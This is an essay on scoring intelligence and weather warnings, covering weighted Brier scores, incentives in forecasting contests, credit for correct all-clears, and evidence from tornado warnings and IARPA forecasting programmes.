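Suppose analysts forecast next year's deaths from terrorism by giving the chance that they will exceed 10, 100 and 1,000. The agency calculates a Brier score for each of the three answers and adds them up. With a threshold at every possible number, this becomes the continuous ranked probability score, which Lerch and colleagues used to compare the economic models. To emphasise catastrophes, the agency multiplies the score for the 1,000-death question by 20 every year, whether or not a catastrophe occurs. The penalty for exaggerating the risk of a catastrophe is therefore also 20 times larger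 in years without one. Analysts get the best expected score on each question by reporting the probability they believe, and multiplying a question's score by a fixed number does not change that.

When Lerch and colleagues applied a threshold-weighted score to their simulation, the well-informed forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. The more flexible economic model also regained its lead. Weather researchers now use these scores widely. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) reports a comparison using them in which human meteorologists predicted extreme temperatures better than automated guidance did.

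The same idea works for a yes-or-no forecast if the thresholds are the probabilities at which different users would act. A user who penalizes the analyst *t* for a false alarm and 1 − *t* for a miss should act when the probability is above *t*, by the warning-threshold formula in the worked example. If users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average penalty is exactly half the Brier score. An honest probability is best for each user, so it remains best however the agency weights them. An agency worried about rare attacks can therefore give more weight to users with low thresholds. The user who acts at 1/21 penalizes a miss 20 times as much as a false alarm, so the score can penalize misses heavily without giving analysts a reason to inflate their probabilities.

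The penalties for misses and false alarms have to match the threshold above which a forecast counts as a warning. Suppose the agency sets a penalty of 20 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, but counts a forecast as a warning only if it is above 50%. An analyst who believes the probability is 10% then expects a penalty of 2 for reporting 10% and 0.9 for reporting 60%. If the agency lowers the threshold to 1/21, the analyst can report 10% and expect the same penalty of 0.9.

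Threshold weighting also has drawbacks. An agency that used only the 1/21 threshold would give forecasts of 6% and 90% the same score, so it should keep some weight on the other thresholds. Lerch and colleagues also found that weighted scores were generally not much better than ordinary ones at identifying the better forecaster, and were sometimes worse when the weight fell on very rare events. For example, an event with a 1% chance on each of 100 independent occasions has a 37% chance of never happening. If it never happens, an analyst who said 0% every time would score better than one who correctly said 1%, and extra weight on the event would widen the gap.

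Scoring single-number forecasts requires more care. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) examines a threshold-weighted squared error that penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. With a threshold of 40°C, forecasting 42°C when the temperature reaches 38°C incurs a penalty of 12 points, while the opposite error incurs 4. The paper warns that this could encourage less extreme forecasts. An agency that adopted such a score to reduce overwarning might cause underwarning.

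### Letting overseers choose the weights

Under Tetlock and Mellers's proposal, overseers would choose how heavily to weight misses and false alarms in a score, and would have to defend that choice in public. Tetlock and Mellers think this might restrain overseers from attacking each other, because each side would have to explain an awkward trade-off.

Tetlock and Mellers sensibly have overseers, rather than analysts, choose the weights. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) likewise recommends that the user of a forecast should ideally choose them, not the forecaster. But Tetlock and Mellers do not specify how the weights would enter the score, and that determines whether the score rewards overwarning. If the agency multiplies the error whenever an attack occurs, an analyst who believes the probability is 5% gets the best expected score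 by reporting 51% when the overseer chooses a weight of 20, and 21% when the overseer chooses a weight of 5. Both reports overstate the analyst's belief, and no single report is best under both weights.

Because an agency knows the weight, it could work out analysts' true beliefs from their inflated reports, but only if analysts responded to the incentive exactly as the formula predicts. People rarely do. Some would inflate fully, some a little and some not at all.

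The proposal works much better with threshold weights, because overseers can disagree about which decisions matter most and an analyst still does best under every overseer's score by giving the same honest probability. The agency could instead reward analysts on the ordinary Brier score and give overseers the outcome-weighted figures only as a description of past errors. This is riskier, because managers who must explain a bad weighted score to a committee will probably pass the pressure on to their analysts.

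### Is overestimating a threat the right mistake?

An analyst might accept all this and still argue that it is better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock heard the same defence in his 2005 study of political experts from "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big idea and forecast worse than others. He tried adjusting the scores to allow for such arguments, but none of his adjustments closed the gap between the hedgehogs and the other experts, according to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*.

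The harm from a miss belongs in the threshold for action, and counting it again in the probability can distort decisions badly. Suppose a minister considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and so acts on any probability above 1/21. If the analyst also multiplies the odds by 20 to be safe, the minister will act whenever the analyst's real belief is above 1/401, or about 0.25%. That threshold would be right only if a miss were 400 times as bad.

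Hoga and Lehmann also reject caution as a reason for overstating risks, and find it far more plausible that experts overstate them to protect their reputations.

Real ministers do not apply thresholds consistently, and one who hears "5%" may round it down to nothing. If the analyst knows that this minister ignores everything below 10%, reporting 12% instead of 5% would lead to a better decision and add less than 0.005 to the expected Brier penalty. A scoring rule will not stop an analyst who believes that exaggerating will save lives.

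But the trick works only while the minister doesn't know about it. Once readers learn that the agency writes 12% when it means 5%, they will discount its other numbers, even those it reported honestly. The report may also go to people who don't ignore small risks, and they will overreact. The analyst would do better to write that the chance is about 5%, that this is several times higher than last year, and that the government has agreed to act on anything above 1/21. This makes the small number hard to overlook without distorting it. If the minister still does nothing, the record will show that the warning was clear.

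That answer depends on whether the government has agreed on a threshold. If it has refused, an analyst could openly recommend precautions in a separate sentence from the estimate. This mixes advice with analysis more than some agencies would like, but it is better than hiding the advice in an inflated probability.

### Prizes for the best forecaster

An agency might use a proper score but still encourage exaggeration by rewarding only the top scorer. Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which raises her chance of winning to 80% by her own estimate.

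The best forecaster may even have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which Alice correctly gives an event a 50% chance, while Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens, and Charlie wins if it doesn't.

In 2017, Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, ran a contest to predict American college basketball results. The winner explained that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

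For rare threats, a prize for the most accurate forecast can lead analysts to understate or overstate the risk. Suppose ten analysts all believe that an attack has a 2% chance. If nine of them say 2%, the tenth can say 0% and win with 98% probability. Once everyone says 0%, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning a random tie-break, which is better than the 2% chance of winning with a higher forecast. With more than 50 analysts, each one's chance in the tie-break falls below 2%, so one of them would do better by exaggerating the risk. A prize would therefore tend to produce false reassurance in a small office, and a few exaggerated warnings as well in a large contest.

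Asking more questions does not reliably solve the problem. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that weak contestants exaggerate because they need luck to win, whereas a strong leader may understate its confidence. In the paper's example, one forecaster knows that each event has either a 90% or a 10% chance, while the rivals know nothing and say 50%. With at least 32 questions, the expert has a better chance of winning by saying 70% and 30% than by staying close to the truth, because the less accurate forecasts produce a steadier score. But Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants will be roughly honest if each is unsure enough about the events and about how good the other is.

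Contestants who can see the rankings have a further reason to gamble near the end. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes how a forecaster in second place who believes an event is 55% likely might say 100% to try to overtake the leader, and it recommends collecting all forecasts in advance. It also calculates that over 100 questions, a forecaster who is always about 10 points off has a 16% chance of beating, by luck, a rival who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance falls to 2%.

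Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that always picks the same winner from the same forecasts and results can make honesty strictly the best policy. Their solution is a lottery. With *n* contestants, each one's chance of winning a question is

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better. A contestant can't affect the other scores, so the only way to improve the odds is to improve the expected value of a proper score. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster thinks she has a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%. For a contest with many independent questions, the organisers hold one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most.

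The lotteries encourage honest forecasts, but they also make the result depend more on luck. Frongillo and colleagues note that even a perfect forecaster facing 99 hopeless ones would win each lottery only 2% of the time, against just under 1% for each rival. The number of questions needed to find a good forecaster therefore grows slightly faster than the number of contestants. Frongillo and colleagues propose another method that also picks the winner partly at random. It needs far fewer questions, but it guarantees only that contestants will report something close to what they believe.

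In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no important contest that has used either method, and they think organisers dislike choosing winners at random. They suggest scoring each forecaster against a combination of the other forecasters' answers, with more weight given to forecasters who have proved accurate. Somebody who says 6% about an event that then happens might be scored against a consensus of 4% instead of against the outcome. In tests on real forecasting data, this method predicted contestants' later performance better than the usual ranking did. However, they have not proved that honest forecasting is the best strategy under this method in practice. In an agency, analysts who share a fear of blame may also all inflate their forecasts, which could inflate the consensus too.

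An intelligence agency can avoid most of these difficulties by rewarding all analysts according to their own scores instead of holding a contest. Contest organisers like a single large prize because it attracts publicity and is simple to pay, but neither matters much to an employer. Promotion is harder to fix. If ten analysts compete for one senior post and the agency gives it to whoever has the best Brier score, it has unintentionally created a winner-takes-all contest.

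## How can a correct all-clear earn credit?

A proper score gives an analyst the same reason to be honest whether or not an attack comes. But most people who judge analysts never look at a score, and they seldom notice when an attack doesn't come. Cynthia Grabo, who spent 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, wrote in *Warning Intelligence* (1987), "A non-event attracts no attention." She was writing about successful warnings, which go unnoticed because nobody can prove that they averted a disaster. A correct all-clear is even harder to notice, because nobody does anything in response to it.

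An all-clear can also look like poor value. Tetlock and Mellers observe that governments do not spend tens of billions of dollars on intelligence to hear that things will probably stay the same, even though that is often the best forecast.

### Few explicit proposals

Smith (1969), who helped to produce American intelligence estimates at the CIA, reckoned in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that those written since 1950 contained at least 25,000 judgments. He would not have been proud even if 95% had proved correct, because most were "simply too easy". He compared such a record to a major league team's batting average against amateurs. Senior readers judged the whole output by the two or three estimates that mattered to them, and when they commented emphatically, it was almost always to criticize. Smith concluded that a complete tally was impossible and would not be a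 fair measure anyway.

The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) recommends that analysts attach numerical probabilities to their forecasts and that agencies keep all the forecasts in a database. One sample forecast gives a leader a 90% chance of still being in power at the end of the year, which is an all-clear about a coup. The database would record correct all-clears like this one only because it would record every forecast.

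McClelland set out the "correctly quiet" cell in a chapter of the companion volume, the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011). He expects that keeping score would show that analysts perform much better day to day than policymakers give them credit for. It would also take analysts little time, since other researchers could do the scoring. In the same volume, Tetlock and Mellers come closest to proposing a reward. They suggest that judging analysts on results could compensate dissenters for the career damage of taking unpopular positions, "and then some". They are writing about dissent in general, but in an office where people dread missing an attack, the dissenter will often be the person who gives the all-clear.

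Explicit proposals to reward correct all-clears are therefore few, and none of these works describes a trial of one.

### Why counting all-clears fails

Giving credit simply by counting correct all-clears would favour people who never warn. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 cases end in an attack. Someone who always says "no" is right 990 times. An analyst who catches eight of the attacks and raises 40 false alarms is right only 958 times. If a miss harms the country 20 times as much as a false alarm, always saying "no" does 200 units of harm and the analyst's errors do 80, yet the count ranks the analyst lower.

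To illustrate the problem, Tetlock and Mellers use the example of summer in Phoenix, Arizona, where a forecaster can be right nearly every day by predicting no rain.

A fixed credit for each correct all-clear could still correct a warning threshold that is too low. In the original worked example, superiors blamed the analyst 100 units for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, so the analyst warned at any probability above 1/101. If they also gave *R* units of credit for each correct all-clear, the threshold would be

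warning threshold = (1 + *R*) ÷ (101 + *R*)

A credit of 4 units raises the analyst's threshold to 5/105, or 1/21, which is the country's preferred threshold. But the agency can choose the right credit only if it knows how much blame the analyst expects for a miss. If the analyst expects 20 units, the threshold was already right, and the same credit raises it to 5/25, or 20%, causing serious underwarning. A fixed credit also rewards ruling out an absurd threat as much as ruling out a plausible one.

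### Credit against a reference forecast

The agency can instead base the credit on how hard the all-clear was to give, by comparing the analyst's Brier score with that of a reference forecast, such as the average of colleagues' forecasts.

Take the embassy that should evacuate only if the probability of an attack is above 20%. The analyst's colleagues say 30% and the analyst says 5%. If nothing happens, the colleagues' squared error is 0.09 and the analyst's is 0.0025, so the analyst gains 0.0875. If the attack happens, the errors are 0.49 and 0.9025, and the analyst loses 0.4125. If the true probability is 5%, the analyst's expected gain is

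0.95 × 0.0875 − 0.05 × 0.4125 = 0.0625

The expected credit equals the square of the 25-point gap between the two forecasts. The same rule holds for any analyst who states the correct probability, so the expected credit grows quickly with the size of the disagreement. An analyst who says 5% when everybody else says 5% gains nothing, whatever happens. Ruling out absurd threats also earns almost nothing, because colleagues rule them out too.

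An analyst does not earn credit just for disagreeing with colleagues. If the colleagues' forecast of 30% is correct, an analyst who says 5% can expect to lose 0.0625. The analyst can expect to gain only if the true probability is below 17.5%, halfway between the two forecasts.

With a score that the analyst cannot affect subtracted, honest forecasts still earn the best expected score, but the analyst has no stronger incentive to make them. The subtraction does help superiors recognize a courageous all-clear. A correct all-clear at 5% gets the same ordinary Brier score whether it was courageous or routine, but the courageous one gets a better comparative score, which superiors can reward with praise, pay or promotion. Without a reward the analyst values, a gain of 0.0875 will do little to offset the fear of an inquiry.

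### Choosing the reference

The credit for the same 5% forecast depends heavily on the reference:

| Reference forecast | Gain if nothing happens | Gain if the attack happens | Expected gain if the true probability is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues at 30% | 0.0875 | −0.4125 | 0.0625 |
| Colleagues at 10% | 0.0075 | −0.0925 | 0.0025 |
| Colleagues at 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base rate of 1% | −0.0024 | 0.0776 | 0.0016 |

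A low base rate is a poor benchmark for crediting all-clears. An analyst who persuades a frightened office to lower its estimate of the risk from 30% to 5% scores slightly worse than a forecast of the base rate when nothing happens, and so gets no credit for preventing a needless evacuation. The base rate is better suited to rewarding good warnings. A base rate can also be hard to define. Tetlock and Mellers ask what anyone could have used in 1991 as the base rate for the collapse of a multiethnic empire like the Soviet Union.

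Colleagues' forecasts work better as a benchmark, especially where fear of blame is widespread. If fear pushes everyone else's forecast from 10% to 30%, the expected reward for an honest forecast of 5% becomes 25 times as large. So the credit is greatest where overwarning is worst, as long as someone is willing to disagree first.

An analyst might exploit this by withholding reassuring evidence from colleagues. Suppose the analyst learns that the source of an alarming report made it up. Telling the others would lower their estimates, and the analyst would lose the credit for being less alarmed than they were. To discourage this, an agency could require everyone to share evidence before forecasting, collect the forecasts separately, and also give the team credit for its combined forecast.

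Analysts could also be compared with a prediction market, in which people bet on events. Tetlock and Mellers want agencies to show how their records compare with those of such public competitors. Analysts would find it harder to influence a market than their own office. But a market without access to secret information may be easy to beat, so the comparison would partly reward analysts for their security clearance.

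### Putting all-clears on record

Analysts need to record an all-clear before anyone knows the outcome. Otherwise, overseers cannot tell an analyst who studied a threat and dismissed it from one who never looked. Overseers could set a list of questions with fixed deadlines, such as whether a particular army will cross a particular border by the end of June, and require a probability for each. If overseers choose the questions, analysts cannot fill their records with easy questions.

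The list should include some threats that nobody is worried about. Smith imagines an estimate from 1958 that began by assuming no change in relations between the Soviet Union and China. Few people would have questioned that assumption at the time, but it would later have ranked among the worst errors, because the two countries soon became enemies. An all-clear hidden in an assumption can do as much harm as one in a headline, and nobody will score it unless someone has turned it into a question.

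Agencies could also record the warnings that analysts considered and dropped, along with the evidence, the probability and the reason for dropping them. This would show that analysts held back deliberately. But after an attack, investigators would seize on any dropped warning about it, and analysts who foresee this may issue every warning they draft to protect themselves.

The log would protect analysts only if investigators had to consider all of it. Suppose that attacks followed 3 of 200 dropped warnings. That rate, 1.5%, is well below the country's threshold of 1/21 (about 4.8%), so dropping warnings of this kind was sensible even though three of the decisions turned out terribly. The National Research Council asks the head of American intelligence to ensure that agencies use numerical forecasts for feedback rather than "destructive criticism". A log of dropped warnings would need the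 same protection.

### Crediting the end of an alert

An alert that continues after the danger has passed is a false alarm whose burden grows every day. It is also hard to end. Grabo notes that analysts are extremely reluctant to change a view they have put in print, which she calls "pride of previous position".

Daily scoring gives analysts a reason to lower their forecasts promptly when a threat recedes. Suppose two analysts put the chance of an attack within 30 days at 30%. After ten days, good evidence arrives that the attackers have gone home. One analyst lowers the forecast to 5% for the remaining 20 days, and the other leaves it at 30%. If no attack occurs, the first analyst's average Brier score is about 0.032 and the second's is 0.09. Some of this difference would appear even without new evidence, because the chance of an attack before a fixed deadline usually falls as the deadline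 approaches, so the fairest comparison is with colleagues who update their forecasts on the same days.

Quiet alone is weak evidence that a threat has gone. In the early months of the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. Grabo describes how warnings that were valid when issued came to look false, so the French and Dutch failed to alert their forces for the real attack on 10 May 1940. An analyst who lowered the forecast after each postponement would have earned credit all winter. The agency therefore needs to keep scoring forecasts after an alert ends and check whether analysts lowered them because of new evidence or only because they were tired of waiting.

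### Reviewing quiet cases

Scores do not show whether an analyst had good reasons for an all-clear. An agency needs reviewers to judge that, but it usually has them examine only failures. Chan, in *The Intelligence of Stupidity* (1979), argued that retrospective case studies of failed warnings are biased in important ways.

Suppose reviewers study ten missed attacks and find that analysts dismissed an alarming report before eight of them. The reviewers then examine 50 quiet cases chosen at random and find that analysts dismissed a similar report in 40. The proportion is 80% in both groups, so the reports did not help distinguish real threats from harmless cases. If the reviewers had studied only the missed attacks, the dismissals would have looked like negligence, and the reviewers would have told analysts to take such reports more seriously, causing more false alarms.

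The National Research Council similarly points out that people give too much credit to investment advisers who predicted a market crash, without knowing how many crashes the same advisers wrongly predicted.

A random review can also catch careless all-clears that happened to be right. If one in ten is careless, a sample of 50 has more than a 99% chance of including at least one. Analysts would know that a quiet outcome does not guarantee a good review. Those whose reasoning holds up would have a favourable assessment on file, which could help them if a later all-clear proves wrong.

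Reviewers must examine cases where nothing happened as thoroughly as the failures, with the same questions and the same access to sources. Ideally they would not know the outcome. If they do, they could first list reasons why events might have gone the other way. The National Research Council describes an experiment in which physicians who listed reasons for several possible diagnoses showed less hindsight bias, the tendency to think one would have foreseen what happened.

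An agency could schedule such reviews in advance. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center holds "pause and learn" sessions at project milestones, so a session does not imply that anything has gone wrong. American intelligence already draws a random sample of reports for its annual tradecraft ratings. Adding all-clears to the sample and sending analysts the results for their own work would be a fairly small change.

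### False alarm or prevented attack?

When nothing happens, either an all-clear or a warning could deserve the credit. Suppose one analyst says an attack is unlikely, another warns of one, and the government tightens security. If no attack follows, either the first analyst was right or the second analyst's warning saved lives.

The Defense Post's *The Warning Dilemma*, a commentary by the intelligence analyst Jacob Scheidemann, gives the example of police who increase security after a tip about a planned attack on a concert, and then nothing happens. Scheidemann wants agencies to record the probability of an attack before they intervene and any change in the adversary's behaviour afterwards, such as a group that stops communicating after an alert or a suspicious vehicle that returns to its base when guards appear. He concedes that such measures are inexact.

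Claims of prevented attacks could encourage overwarning. Agencies make these claims partly to justify funding, and an agency that claims a prevented attack whenever a warning is followed by quiet has a strong incentive to warn often and to state high probabilities. A group may also go silent after an alert simply because it fears the police. Someone outside the agency should decide whether the evidence points to an actual plan.

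Conditional forecasts are a better test. Before the government decides whether to take precautions, analysts estimate the probability of an attack with and without them, for example 10% with precautions and 40% without. If the government takes precautions, the agency scores only the 10% forecast, so the analyst is not penalised when they work.

However, nobody then tests the 40%, so an analyst could exaggerate it without risking a lower score. Smith saw the same difficulty with estimates of how other countries would respond to a policy the United States never adopted. The solution is to look at cases where the government took no precautions. Suppose that in 20 separate cases of this kind, analysts had put the chance of attack without precautions at 40%. About eight attacks should follow. If there are only two, the forecasts were almost certainly too high, since accurate ones would produce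 two or fewer attacks less than once in 200 times.

This comparison is fair only if the cases where nobody acted resemble those where someone did. Governments tend to act on the most convincing warnings, so the ones they ignore may have been weaker from the start. An agency could randomly choose which borderline cases get cheap precautions, such as extra patrols, but no government would do that with a credible nuclear threat.

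Captured documents, confessions or archives can later settle some cases by showing that an attack was ready and the precautions stopped it, or that no attack was ever planned. This evidence may arrive decades later, too late to help anyone's career. Until then, the agency should mark the case as unresolved instead of counting it as a false alarm or a success. It should also watch for analysts whose warnings nearly always end up unresolved.

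### What remains undecidable

If no such evidence appears, nobody can tell whether a particular warning was a false alarm. Suppose that precautions stop three-quarters of real attacks. After a warning, precautions and a quiet month, the chance that the government prevented an attack is one in three if the original risk was 40%, but only about 8% if it was 10%. We would therefore need to know the original risk to judge the warning, but the analyst's estimate of that risk is what we are trying to check.

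Tetlock and Mellers point out that if an agency had held usable information about the attacks of 11 September 2001, the attacks would not have happened. The official who acted on it might then have faced complaints about needless disruption at airports. The largest claims about what intelligence achieved are the hardest to check. An article in War on the Rocks endorses former CIA official Richard Kerr's view that intelligence helped keep the Cold War from becoming a real war. This may be true, but there is no second Cold War with worse intelligence to compare it with.

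An all-clear can change events too. If it leads a government to withdraw patrols, an adversary may seize the opportunity, and a forecast that was right with the patrols in place becomes wrong. Analysts should therefore state which precautions an all-clear assumes. An estimate of "5% with the present patrols and 15% without them" is a much safer basis for a decision than 5% alone.

### Does credit breed complacency?

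The most serious objection to rewarding all-clears is that analysts may learn to give them too easily. On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, whose military intelligence service had considered war unlikely until the last day. The service had also considered war unlikely that spring, when Israel made expensive preparations for a war that did not come. A scheme like the one above would have rewarded the correct all-clear in the spring and might have made the service even more confident in October.

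In *The Victims of Success*, Gokarn compares two Israeli intelligence failures with Israel's success in 1967. He concludes that complacency after success is the most plausible condition for surprise attacks, though analytical failure and confirmation bias also played a part. Three cases cannot establish this firmly, because many things differed between them. But the idea is reasonable, and it does not depend on formal rewards, because people remember that they were right last time even if nobody keeps a record.

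Supporters of scoring can reply that a proper score heavily penalizes a confident but wrong all-clear. Suppose the Israeli service had said 5% in each of five crises while a reference forecast said 30%. It would have gained 0.35 in total from four correct all-clears and lost 0.4125 on the fifth, which was wrong, leaving it below zero. Counting correct calls would have given it four successes out of five.

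This reply is only partly convincing. The penalty comes after an attack, so a careless analyst can look excellent until then. If the true risk is 30% each time, an analyst who always says 5% has a 70% chance of being ahead of the reference after one case. The chance is still about 15% after ten independent cases and 2% after 50. No country faces 50 possible invasions by the same neighbour in one analyst's career, so the agency would have to pool many kinds of question, and skill at one kind may not carry over to another.

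The Brier score also penalizes excessive certainty only lightly. If the attack happens, an analyst who said 5% scores 0.4125 worse than a reference forecast of 30%, and one who said 0% scores only a little worse than that, at 0.51 below the reference. The logarithmic score is a stronger deterrent because its penalty for a mistaken 0% is infinite.

A better safeguard is to tell whoever has to act how much risk remains. Grabo thinks that even an estimated 10% chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in early December 1941 would probably have led the Americans to disperse their fleet. The analyst who gave that estimate would have considered an attack unlikely, and the fleet would still have been safer. Analysts who give an all-clear should likewise earn credit for the probability they state, never for promising that nothing will happen.

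The American estimate on Cuba in September 1962 shows how easily readers can think a threat has been ruled out when analysts may have meant only that it was unlikely. Smith says the estimators never wrote that the Soviet Union would "probably" not put missiles there, but that the overall tone gave that impression. Robert Kennedy later wrote that they had ruled the missiles out without reservation. In Smith's view, they probably meant that the move was unlikely but so dangerous that the government should prepare for it. If they had written that and given a probability, they would still have scored poorly, but the president would have had a clear reason to keep looking for missiles.

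## What happened when public agencies kept score?

Proposals to reward correct all-clears remain largely untested, but public agencies have scored warnings and forecasts for decades. The US National Weather Service records how many tornadoes it warns of and how many of its warnings are false alarms. American intelligence agencies have sponsored forecasting tournaments and ran a prediction market on their classified network for about ten years. The weather forecasters issued real warnings under public pressure, while the intelligence programmes relied mostly on volunteers who risked little.

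### Tornado warnings

*Reevaluating Performance in the Statistical Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Schoor, Gibbs and Camp, 2018) traces the service's measures to the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993. The service has targets for the probability of detection (the share of tornadoes that had a warning), the false alarm ratio (the share of warnings that no tornado followed) and the lead time. The false alarm ratio differs from the false-alarm rate on a ROC curve, which is the share of harmless cases that led to a warning.

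Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, used signal detection theory to separate changes in forecasters' skill from changes in their threshold for issuing a warning. In 1986, 26% of tornadoes had a warning before they began, and by 2003, 72% did. Part of the rise came from better discrimination, which improved in the early 1990s, most likely because of a new radar system, and again in the early 2000s. In the late 1990s, forecasters' discrimination did not improve, and they caught more tornadoes by warning more readily.

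In 2012 the threshold moved the other way. Averaging the annual figures before and after that year gives these results:

| | 2008–2011 | 2013–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes with a warning before they began | 66% | 51% |
| Tornadoes with a warning only after they began | 9% | 13% |
| Tornadoes with no warning | 25% | 37% |

The false alarm ratio, which had been about 75%, fell along with the detection rate. Discrimination stayed much the same, so forecasters were demanding more evidence before they warned but had become no better at recognising tornadoes. Brooks and Correia link this change to calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, especially the one that struck Joplin, Missouri. Severe thunderstorm warnings, which came under no such pressure, hardly changed in 2012. More difficult storms would not explain the figures, because they should have increased false alarms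 as well as misses. Kennedy, Brooks and Correia (2019), in *NWS Tornado Warnings*, found the same joint fall in detection and false alarms in regional figures up to 2017.

The Weather Service also shortened its warnings in 2012, typically from 45 minutes to 30, which accounts for part of the fall in detection. The average lead time for tornadoes with advance warning dropped from 18.8 minutes to 15.6. But shorter warnings should, if anything, raise the false alarm ratio, because a tornado has less time to appear before the warning expires. So the fall in false alarms still suggests a higher threshold for issuing warnings.

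Brooks and Correia calculate that, at the service's skill level just before 2012, cutting the false alarm ratio by one percentage point lowers the detection rate by about two percentage points. Their model assumes that a tenth of the storms forecasters consider produce tornadoes. Suppose forecasters with a skill level (d′) of 1.2 consider 1,000 storms. If they set the warning threshold to catch 66 of the 100 tornadoes, they raise about 193 false alarms. If they raise the threshold so that they catch only 51, they raise about 106. The higher threshold avoids about 87 false alarms but misses 15 more tornadoes, so it is better only if a missed tornado does less than about six times as much harm as a false alarm.

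Brooks and Correia knew of no research that estimated these costs, so it is unclear whether the new threshold was better or worse than the old one. Most of the extra misses were weak tornadoes, which makes the change look less alarming. The official targets cannot reflect this because they are the same for tornadoes of any strength, as Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024) point out in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle*.

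The definitions of the measures could also mislead. Until October 2007, the service counted a tornado as detected even if the warning came after it had begun, so it could have had a perfect detection rate without warning of any tornado in advance. The service also recorded a lead time of zero for every tornado without an advance warning, so the official average lead time rose for years as forecasters warned of more tornadoes in advance. The average for tornadoes with advance warning stayed at about 19 minutes throughout.

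In Tetlock and Mellers's beta-shift cycle, an agency lowers its threshold for issuing warnings after a disaster. The Weather Service instead raised its threshold within about a year of the Joplin tornado. This is the best evidence from any of these programmes that complaints about false alarms can counteract the pressure to overwarn. It does not establish that forecasters had been overwarning out of fear. Brooks and Correia studied the warnings as a whole, so we cannot tell from their figures which forecasters were worried about criticism and which were following a change in policy.

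### The forecasting tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research into new methods for American intelligence agencies. Through its Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme, it asked research teams to find the best way to collect and combine forecasts from large numbers of people. From 2011, IARPA gave the teams about 100 to 150 questions a year, according to Horowitz's *Good judgment in forecasting international affairs and an invitation for season 3*. Each question needed a definite event and a deadline, like the earlier question about North Korean missile tests.

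Mellers and Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of the project's participants made about 199 events over two years. That is about 200 forecasts each, enough to distinguish skill from luck far better than a few famous successes can. Some people were consistently better than others. The best forecasters tended to score well on reasoning tests, know more about politics and be more open-minded. They also spent longer on each question and updated their forecasts more often.

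An agency could copy some of what worked. Forecasters trained in probabilistic reasoning were more accurate, as were those on teams that shared information and discussed their reasons. The project also used an algorithm to identify the most accurate forecasters, called superforecasters, and give their answers more weight in the combined forecast. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, consider this especially important for anyone who wants to use a crowd's forecasts.

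*A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) reports that the project's forecasts beat those of the agencies' classified prediction market by 25–30%. If so, amateurs using public information outperformed professionals with access to secrets. But the figure comes from an interview with Tetlock, who had an interest in the result, and outsiders cannot easily check a comparison with a classified market.

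None of this tested whether scoring reduces defensive overwarning. Participants who wrongly dismissed a threat got a worse score but faced no inquiry, as in the experiment on accountability for method and results.

### Later research programmes

Ciocca and colleagues list several related programmes that IARPA went on to fund. One, from 2013 to 2015, used crowds to forecast developments in science and technology. Another, Open Source Indicators (2012–2015), scored automated systems on their warnings about real events such as riots and disease outbreaks. This task is closer to a warning analyst's work than a forecasting tournament is, although software, unlike an analyst, does not fear blame.

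The Hybrid Forecasting Competition combined human forecasts with statistical models. IARPA says that the research ended in May 2020 after nearly three years, and that it improved accuracy by 10% over a system that used people alone. In 2018 the agency also offered prizes for accurate forecasting methods in its Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge.

A programme that ran from 2017 to 2021 studied counterfactual forecasting, which means estimating what would have happened under different circumstances. Better methods for this would help agencies tell a false alarm from a warning that prevented an attack. Ciocca and colleagues expect the programme's data to help future research, but they do not report that any agency used it to score warnings.

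### A market for people with security clearances

American officials had tried to set up a prediction market before. In 2003 the Defense Department's research agency announced a Policy Analysis Market, in which people would bet on political events. Mandel notes that the agency cancelled it a day later, after an outcry about gambling on national security.

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market opened in 2010 on a classified network. Participants used points instead of money to trade contracts on future events. A contract might be worth 1 point if North Korea tested a nuclear weapon by a certain date. A price of 0.6 points would then imply a 60% chance of a test. Traders who thought the true chance was 80% could expect to profit by buying, which would push the price up.

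According to Samotin and colleagues, 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts on the prediction market. Yet one interviewee estimated that finished intelligence reports cited it only 10 to 20 times in total. Its funding ran out in 2020.

### The market and the written reports

In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the accuracy of the prediction market with that of the agencies' ordinary written reports. They turned the forecasts in 41 reports from October 2012 to May 2014 into 99 market questions. Each report drew on the views of analysts from several agencies.

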